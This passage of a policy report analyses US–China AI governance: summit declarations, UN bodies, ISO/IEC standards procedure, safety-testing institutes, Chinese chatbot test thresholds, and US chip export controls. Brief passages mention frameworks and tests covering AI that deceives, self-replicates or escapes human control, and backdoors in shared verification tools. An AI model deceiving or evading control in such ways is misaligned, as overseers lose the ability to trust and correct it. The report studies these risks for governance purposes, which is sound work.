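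In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. A text with fewer rules might have satisfied Vance, but Britain wanted a more specific one.

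All three countries signed again in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists seven pillars of the declaration, including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth and science. India's state broadcaster described a consensus on using AI for "economic growth and social good" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two organisations as signatories, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. Late endorsements may explain the difference.

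The United States signed the New Delhi declaration while still opposing global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, and he rejected global governance of AI again in New Delhi. The declaration was compatible with that position because it gave no international body any authority. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that some participants who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

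By contrast, endorsements of REAIM's texts fell at its third summit. More than 50 countries endorsed the first text in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024. Three weeks after the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported that only 40 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the new text. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

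China refused the 2024 text mainly because it contained wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. China also refused the 2026 text, which had no such wording, so the nuclear language cannot fully explain both refusals.

The American refusal in 2026 is also hard to attribute to one phrase. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cites worsening relations between the United States and China and the long delay before the summit. These factors help explain a general loss of enthusiasm but reveal little about what Washington disliked in the text. RSIS rejects another explanation, that new UN resolutions on military AI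 had drawn states away. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions themselves, to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries.

### The United Nations and China's own proposals

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution, co-sponsored by China, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Four months later it adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build and use AI. The Chinese text called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China could read as a criticism of export controls. The United States could accept the phrase because it did not change any export licences.

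UN members then agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up two bodies. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 without a vote. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarise research on AI without prescribing policy. The other is a Global Dialogue in which governments and other groups discuss AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

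China and the United States had agreed on the need for scientific expertise, but the consensus ended when the General Assembly had to appoint the scientists. In February 2026 it approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The American vote could not stop the panel, since only a majority was needed, but it left the UN's main scientific body on AI without the support of the country with the most leading developers.

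Xi Jinping announced China's proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China supports testing AI according to its level of risk and calls for an international governance body within the UN framework. China also opposes technological monopolies and the use of technology to hold back other countries' AI development. Because the proposal combines safety testing with opposition to export controls, Washington can more easily accept parts of it than endorse the whole.

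In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI's benefits more widely, particularly with developing countries. Hosting a new body also gives a country influence over its staff and agenda, so the choice of forum resembles the choice of reporting format in the coordination game.

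The White House's AI plan of July 2025 objected that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for US diplomats to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. The United States therefore objects both to the content of global rules and to who writes them, and weaker wording can address only the first objection.

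### Do signatures reflect shared concern?

Signatures are a poor measure of what governments fear about AI. The same US administration refused the Paris statement and signed the New Delhi one a year later. China refused REAIM's nuclear wording in September 2024, but two months later it reached an understanding with the United States on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons decisions. Differences in the text, the forum and the other signatories more easily explain these reversals than sudden changes in how dangerous officials thought AI was.

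Siddiqui and colleagues offer a better test because they left international declarations out of their study. They compared 44 documents in which American and Chinese institutions addressed mainly domestic audiences, including laws, government policies, technical standards and company reports. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and marked 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI. The team rated the overlap as strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but differed in important ways, and weak if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised an issue differently. Two authors rated each case separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

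| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

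The two countries agreed more about the risks than about what to do about them. Agreement was among the weakest on controls on inputs, which include limits on who may buy or use computing power. It was strong in areas such as reliability and consultation, which involve little rivalry over position.

The ratings can conceal large differences in practice. Both governments called for model evaluations, but American documents focused on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, while Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content. A Chinese think tank's safety benchmark did include hazardous chemicals, but classed them as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. It assessed what the model said, while the American approach also measured how much more a user could do with the model than with an internet search. Both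 governments could therefore sincerely support a declaration on "safety testing" and still run different tests.

There were signs that China and Western states were converging in their views on dangerous AI capabilities. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 document, though it removed the reference from a later draft. Chinese companies also described American evaluations in their reports.

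The study's evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the same passages. Their sample had 30 Chinese documents but only 14 American ones. Nearly half the Chinese passages came from companies, while 85% of the American ones came from the executive branch, so part of the comparison is between Chinese firms and US officials. Many of the American passages came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, so the results are better evidence of what the two countries had in common then than of what their governments would support now.

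Even so, the results make it unlikely that the governments invented all their shared concerns for summits. Institutions in both countries were discussing unreliable systems and stolen models without any foreign diplomat asking them to. The paper therefore recommends government talks about national-security tests and about keeping dangerous models from non-state actors, while leaving commercial product safety to standards bodies.

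### Cheap talk and later commitments

Critics of AI declarations can argue that they are "cheap talk", the game theory term for messages that are free to send and do not bind the sender. After the Geneva conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had agreed it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

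Whether non-binding statements are useful depends on the states' incentives. If China announced that its testers would use the American reporting format, the announcement would be believable because China would only hurt itself by going back on it.

Declarations help less in the stag hunt over AI agents and cyber weapons. A government that planned to break its promise would still want its rival to hold back, because its payoff would then be 3 rather than 2. It would promise restraint as readily as an honest government, so the promise alone should do little to reassure the other side. The prisoner's dilemma over untested models has the same problem. A declaration can help governments agree on definitions and formats, but they need inspections or other evidence that is hard to fake before they can rely on each other's restraint.

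The declarations also carry some risk for the governments that sign them, which would explain why some governments refuse and why diplomats have stayed up until half past three arguing over "negotiate" and "elaborate". Governments seem to expect that others will quote their words back to them or use today's text as the starting point for a stronger one.

Consensus texts have sometimes led to further work. At Bletchley, governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, and China was among the countries that nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. REAIM's sponsors took its ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The UN's work on AI went from general resolutions to a standing panel in less than two years.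 These are mostly commitments to meet and study, and some might have come about without the earlier texts, but they give officials and scientists from the US and China regular reasons to talk.

Other efforts have stalled. In 2025, an independent commission on military AI made five core recommendations to REAIM. RSIS found that states included only two in the following year's text, those on respect for law and ethics and on human responsibility. States left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The forum and the network would not have restricted any weapons, but they would have needed money and staff.

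States that want stronger rules can leave the consensus forum. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so and concluded their own treaty in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could include the prohibitions that Russia struck out in Geneva, but the same three countries might well not join.

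## How standards for AI safety testing are set

Standards committees and government testing institutes work out what an AI safety test should contain, which a declaration endorsing "safety testing" can leave open. They argue over definitions, sample sizes and how to report results. The United States and China sit on the same international committee for AI standards, but the government institutes that test the most capable models have formed a network without China.

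### From proposal to publication

The main international standards for AI come from a subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, and added subcommittee 42 for AI in 2017.

A national standards body represents each member country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). China's is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China. The American one, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation that relies on advisory groups to work out the US position. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists INCITS, an industry standards committee, as the administrator of the advisory group for JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee whose work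 includes AI. American companies therefore have a large part in deciding how the United States votes.

Suppose the Canadian body wants a standard format for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. Its proposal would go through these stages under the two organisations' long-standing rules.

| Stage | What happens | What the proposal needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to do the work | Two thirds of those voting, and at least five members willing to supply experts |
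| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | Agreement in the group that the draft is ready |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the group answers the comments | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if consensus is in doubt |
| Enquiry | Every national body in ISO and the IEC may vote | Two thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
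| Approval | Members vote on the final text, unless the enquiry draft passed without technical changes | The same as at enquiry |

Consensus has a looser meaning here than in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which one state could stop. ISO and the IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. Drafters must consider objections and try to resolve them, but they can proceed if they fail.

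If 30 participating members vote on the Canadian draft and nobody else does, it takes eight objections to block it. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical reasons. China or the United States would therefore need seven allies to block the draft, which makes SC 42 harder to obstruct than a treaty conference. A country that loses the vote can still ignore the standard, because using it is voluntary.

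The process is slow, although ISO and the IEC tightened the timetable when they merged their procedures into a single rulebook, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced would apply from 5 October 2026. A Japanese briefing, *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), lists a cut in the first vote from 12 weeks to 8 and a 36-month limit for projects to reach the approval stage. Committees must also drop preliminary ideas that have not advanced after 24 months. Even at the new pace, developers could release several generations of models while a working group finished one document. A standard made of fixed test questions would be out of date when published, but one on how to run and report a test might last.

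A technical specification is meant for subjects that are still developing. It is quicker to produce and skips the enquiry stage. SC 42 used this route for an overview of how to test AI systems, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). The final draft is dated 26 May 2025, and the document entered the publication stage ten weeks later.

### What the AI committee covers and who takes part

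SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, when ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. By April 2026 it had published 45, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. The committee has five working groups, which the Bureau of Indian Standards lists as foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases, and computational approaches. Their output includes documents on vocabulary, data quality, risk management, and the environmental effects of AI systems.

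The committee is building a series of standards on testing. BSI, the British standards body, lists the third part, which covers verifying and validating AI systems, as at the approval stage. It also lists newer drafts on the reliability of AI systems and the risks of generative AI. A joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment has been writing guidance for schemes that certify AI systems.

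None of these standards appears to set a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The committee's testing documents describe the general process of testing.

US–China rivalry is only one possible reason for the gap. Testers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and governments would be reluctant to share details of the tests with dozens of national bodies. Committees also protect their own areas of work. In April 2024, SC 42 objected to the software engineering subcommittee's proposal for a standard on testing machine-learning systems because it overlapped with work already under way, according to a resolution reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

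The United States has the stronger formal position. Its national standards body, ANSI, is the secretariat of SC 42, according to ISO, and also of the parent committee, JTC 1. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* lists 35 participating countries, 65 observers and more than 4,500 experts for the parent committee. A secretariat circulates drafts and organises ballots. It is supposed to be neutral, so the post brings early information and some control over timing, but no extra vote.

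China is nonetheless an active member. It hosted the parent committee's meeting in Chengdu in November 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). Six months later in São Paulo, China and the United States were among the 25 participating members listed (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Each member has one vote but can send many experts to the working groups, and those who write a standard's first draft often have more influence than those who vote on the final version.

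### The testing institutes and China's place beside them

Government institutes can move faster than ISO because they test particular models and don't need dozens of countries to approve the method. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. That November, the United States launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but without China.

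The network's members have tried out common methods on the same models. Bucknall and colleagues report that a pilot exercise used two software platforms for running tests, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. The British institute publishes Inspect's code, so Chinese testers can run it without joining the network. But they miss the discussions of why two institutes got different results from the same model, and a common method is usually worked out in those discussions.

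In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay from a student contest, Yaqi Li interprets such changes as a retreat from the idea that AI poses a shared danger. The new name might also make cooperation easier, because "measurement" is a less political word than "safety". A name is weak evidence for either interpretation.

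China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and two bodies with direct government ties. One of those two is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that had earlier collected voluntary safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, whom Li cites, describe the association as a loose coalition. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint test therefore has to work out which members could agree to one.

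Unofficial contacts have partly filled the gap. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and published a glossary, last updated in January 2026, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Li writes that no mechanism now carries such work to TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, or to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. He would like liaison officers to do this. If he is right, reaching agreement among experts seems to be a smaller obstacle than getting their work into either country's standards.

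### How a Chinese chatbot test differs from an American one

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers risks ranging from biased data to AI that escapes human control. One is that AI could help non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The framework recommends precautions for developers and users but has no test that a model can pass or fail.

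TC260's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, sets pass marks. It is formally a recommendation, but it covers the same ground as the assessment that a company must complete before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a second bank, which contains questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

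In the United States, CAISSI tests frontier models for hacking ability and for help with biological and chemical weapons, by agreement with their developers.

| | Chinese standard for generative AI services | CAISSI's tests in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Banned political content, discrimination, infringement of rights, unreliable answers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
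| Threshold | 90% acceptable answers, 95% correct refusals | No public pass mark |
| Effect of a bad result | The regulator can keep the service off the market | The government cannot block the release |
| Disclosure | The method is public, but the results go to the regulator | The White House has not published the framework for testing |

The Chinese pass marks would make little sense for the American risks, because a 90% pass rate is lenient when a single harmful answer is enough to do the damage. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer to one question in ten will annoy many users. But if it gives a poisoner useful help on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

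Some Chinese laboratories test for the same dangers as American ones. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. For each danger, the framework proposes a "red line" that developers should never cross and a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It concluded that no model had crossed a red line but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

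The tested models are now old, and the laboratory set its own risk thresholds. The tests are still better evidence of shared concern than a summit declaration, because the researchers measured the abilities that worry American officials and published the results, including unfavorable ones about Chinese models. The tests do not show that Chinese regulators would act on such results.

### Which safety work rivals can share

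Bucknall and 21 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, examined the risks each kind of joint safety research might pose to participating countries. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Countries can adopt a shared reporting format through coordination alone, but jointly testing an unreleased model is collaboration and requires far more trust.

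Cooperating with a rival on AI safety carries four risks. The work can unintentionally advance the most capable AI systems, as when a training method that makes models better behaved also makes them more useful. It can help the rival more than the country working with it, especially if the rival is behind and has more to learn. It can expose secrets, because researchers who estimate the threat of AI to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know where that infrastructure is weak. It can also give a partner the chance to commit sabotage, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software.

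They then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research. Verification means ways of checking claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
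| Advances the frontier | Mostly unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Unlikely, except that developers may chase high scores |
| Helps the rival more | Avoidable in many cases | Minimal | Less likely, since all partners share it | Possible, if testers share ways of drawing out a model's best performance |
| Exposes secrets | Possible, about chips and data centres | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Depends on the subject, and serious for hacking |
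| Opens the way to sabotage | Possible, through hidden backdoors | No direct way, though a country can bend a standard in its own favour | Possible, through backdoors or misuse of computers | Small for a shared benchmark, larger for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they add that countries shouldn't avoid the harder areas.

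The case for cooperating on protocols is convincing because a protocol mostly records what all sides already know, so a rival would learn little. The case for cooperating on verification is less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion suggests, since inspectors could learn about a data centre's security and a partner could plant a backdoor in the verification tools to fake compliance. The paper proposes limiting checks to facts that both sides already know and developing the tools in public, where outsiders can look for flaws.

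The ratings are the judgement of researchers, none of whom lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. The researchers did not ask officials which secrets they would risk, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later work. A government might reasonably choose a riskier project if it would prevent more harm.

The paper's best historical example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States described the basic design to the Soviet Union. The lock was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had one too. AI safety tests are harder to share without revealing how the systems work. A testing standard is a protocol for evaluations, and the paper treats protocols as one of the easier areas for cooperation and evaluations as one of the harder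 ones.

### Splitting a biological test

Suppose American and Chinese testers both want to know whether a model helps novices plan dangerous biological work. Each team recruits volunteers with no training in biology and gives them a harmless task that requires similar skills. Half the volunteers can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Experts grade the results without knowing who had access to the model.

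The testers could publish all of that, and they would also need a common way to read the numbers. Say that 20 of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 32 of 100 succeed with the model, an improvement of 12 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.061

and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 standard errors either way, or from roughly zero to 24 points. The model may have given substantial help or none at all. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to between 6 and 18 points.

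Suppose Washington calls a model dangerous if the best estimate is above 10 points, while Beijing does so only if the whole interval around that estimate is. They would reach opposite verdicts from the same data in the larger trial. A standard could fix the size of the groups and the rule for reaching a verdict without teaching either side any biology. It could also require testers to report how many attempts the model had, since ten attempts give very different results from one.

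The rest of the test is more sensitive, because a government that wanted to test for real weapons knowledge rather than a harmless substitute would have to write questions about it.

| Part of the test | Can rivals share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for the trial | Yes | It describes ordinary experimental method |
| Statistical rules | Yes | They work for any subject |
| Reporting format | Yes | It makes results comparable without disclosing content |
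| Overall scores | Often | A score reveals how capable a model is, but not how to use it |
| Questions about weapons | No | They show what experts consider the hard steps, and a developer could train on them |
| Answers and marking guide | No | They come close to instructions |
| Access to an unreleased model | Rarely | A partner could study it, or copy its abilities |

If the United States and China keep their test questions secret, neither can tell whether the other's test is any good. To find out, they could both run their tests on the same open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a model scored 60% on the American test and 20% on the Chinese one, the testers would learn, without sharing any questions, that the tests differ in difficulty or subject. If the tests also ranked six models in the same order, each side would have some reason to trust the other's scores.

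That would still not prove that the tests measure real danger, because a model could score well on both through general ability. Software might eventually allow a closer comparison. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure environments in which a tester can evaluate a model without revealing the test data. Until such tools are reliable, governments would probably not share their best test questions.

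### Patents, markets and surveillance

The United States and China can most easily share a testing procedure when nobody gains money or power from which one is chosen. Once a standard determines who can sell what, both countries may still benefit from agreeing on one, but each has a stake in whose version is adopted.

Patents are one source of conflict. If a standard requires a method that one company has patented, everyone who follows it has to pay for a licence. ISO and the IEC ask patent holders to license such methods free or on reasonable terms, but companies can argue for years over what is reasonable. The problem has been worst in telecommunications, where a phone can't connect to a network without the patented technology. A testing procedure that consists of statistics and a reporting form offers much less to patent, although the secure environments just mentioned might offer more.

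Market access matters more for AI. Suppose Malaysia lets its ministries buy only AI systems that pass a recognised test. If the test resembles the Chinese chatbot standard, Chinese companies already have the paperwork, while American companies have to produce it from scratch. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages such choices because it directs governments to base their rules on international standards where these exist. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this has helped Chinese actors justify imposing standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on foreign companies in China. Chinese actors had largely pushed those standards through and benefited from them. The paper also describes such misuse as the exception.

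Both governments know that a country that adopts one side's test may later buy that side's training courses, software and auditors. Li suggests that the two could jointly train officials in countries that need it, with Singapore as a possible host. That would suit those countries, but each government would give up an advantage it is now trying to gain.

Some disputes concern what a standard is for, as with the surveillance standards that the White House accused Chinese companies of trying to shape. A clear specification for how cameras should label the people they film could help police in different cities exchange records. A government that objects to the surveillance won't be satisfied by a better file format or a share of the royalties. This is a disagreement of principle, like the one Krasner found over broadcasting.

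### What Bessent expects the two sides to exchange

On 10 November 2026, a week before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more direct way to share testing methods. In prepared remarks in New York, he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

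Exchanging practices requires less of the two governments than agreeing on a standard, because neither has to adopt the other's method and each decides how much to disclose. *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, notes that Bessent made no commitment to limit AI development. He spoke of what he expected, so his remarks are evidence of American intentions, not of anything the testers had yet shared.

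He had sounded less even-handed in May. In an interview during the Beijing summit, he said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In the same interview, he spoke of putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and doubted that the two would be talking at all if China led in AI. China might accept an American reporting format, as in the coordination game, but it has less reason to accept a protocol presented as a set of American values.

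Advocates of cooperation often treat standards as the natural place to start. In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute urges both governments to align their safety standards for advanced models, including those that could affect biological research, cyber operations and military decisions. These areas differ in how much testers can safely share. Testers can separate the sensitive questions from the rest of a biological test, but for hacking, even the method for drawing out a model's best performance would be valuable to a rival.

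Standards are therefore only partly an easy area for cooperation. The two countries already write vocabulary and general testing procedures together in SC 42, and they could add a common way to report biological tests with little risk to either. They have not yet done so, which suggests that low risk alone is not enough to make officials act. The work also needs people to do it, and CAISI has little money and no permanent head, while its Chinese counterpart is a coalition whose members have other jobs. A shortage of testers with permission to talk to each other could hinder the exchange Bessent described as much as a disagreement over what to test.

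## How US export controls on computing power work

The United States needs China's participation to exchange testing methods, but it can restrict chip exports on its own. Congress gave the Commerce Department this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has rewritten the parts on AI chips every year since October 2022, sometimes to close loopholes that companies had found and sometimes because the White House had changed its policy on how much companies could sell.

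### From the control list to an inspection

BIS gives each kind of good it controls a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A chip's classification depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, but each one counts for half as much, so the TPP stays the same. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category.

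The exporter must then check the destination, the buyer and the use. If any of them requires a licence, BIS reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows that its case is exceptional. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh the risks without presuming denial. Exporters can't protect themselves by not asking questions, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true.

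TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so these controls would reach few of them if they covered only goods leaving American ports. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American design software and machines to make an AI chip therefore needs a US licence to send it to Shanghai, even if the chip never enters the United States. A foundry that disobeyed would risk losing the American supplies it needs to serve its other customers.

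BIS can also add a buyer to the Entity List, which names foreign people and organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. US companies generally need a licence to send certain items to those on the list, as VOA explains. To find out whether buyers keep to the terms of a sale, officials conduct end-use checks, visiting sites to ask where the goods are and who uses them.

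Enforcement can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

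In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had acted too slowly. He told CNBC that several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that Commerce controlled the decision. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month under scrutiny for his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, then returned within weeks.

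An inspector can count the servers in a Malaysian data centre, but a site visit cannot establish whether the people using them are in Beijing. Megaspeed broke the law if it moved chips to China without a licence, but it may not have if it only rented them out, because the regulations did not clearly cover rentals until November 2026.

### Four years of changes

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, to limit China's ability to buy or make them. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) lists the uses that worried the agency, including military planning, radar, jamming and the surveillance of citizens. BIS was also concerned about sales to civilian buyers, citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", in which the armed forces draw on civilian technology.

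The 2022 limits applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed so that computing power alone could trigger the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the changes as closing loopholes. BIS also began to require a licence for chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could no longer get around the controls by having chips sent to a subsidiary in Singapore.

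The December 2024 rules were aimed more at China's own chip industry. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, they were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list, created two new foreign direct product rules, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

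In January 2025, BIS issued a rule aimed at foundries, which cannot always tell who is behind an order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips, and a foundry or packaging company can overcome that presumption only in specified ways.

The same month, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these measures. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the parameters of some advanced models. A customer could have received chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said that sensitive technology should not move offshore and that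 it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, arguing in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have stifled American innovation.

Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed more than once. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed the decision in July, and Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. This was linkage in the sense used above, because the US made a concession on chips in return for one on minerals.

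In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip with the same TPP as the H100. A month later, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, though Pillsbury notes that it may test a sample from each batch. The chips therefore pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

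These conditions protect the supply of chips for American buyers better than they protect the US position relative to China. The cap and a separate condition on factory capacity keep Chinese orders from displacing American ones. The tariff gives the US government a share of the gain from the sale but does not reduce the harm to US security.

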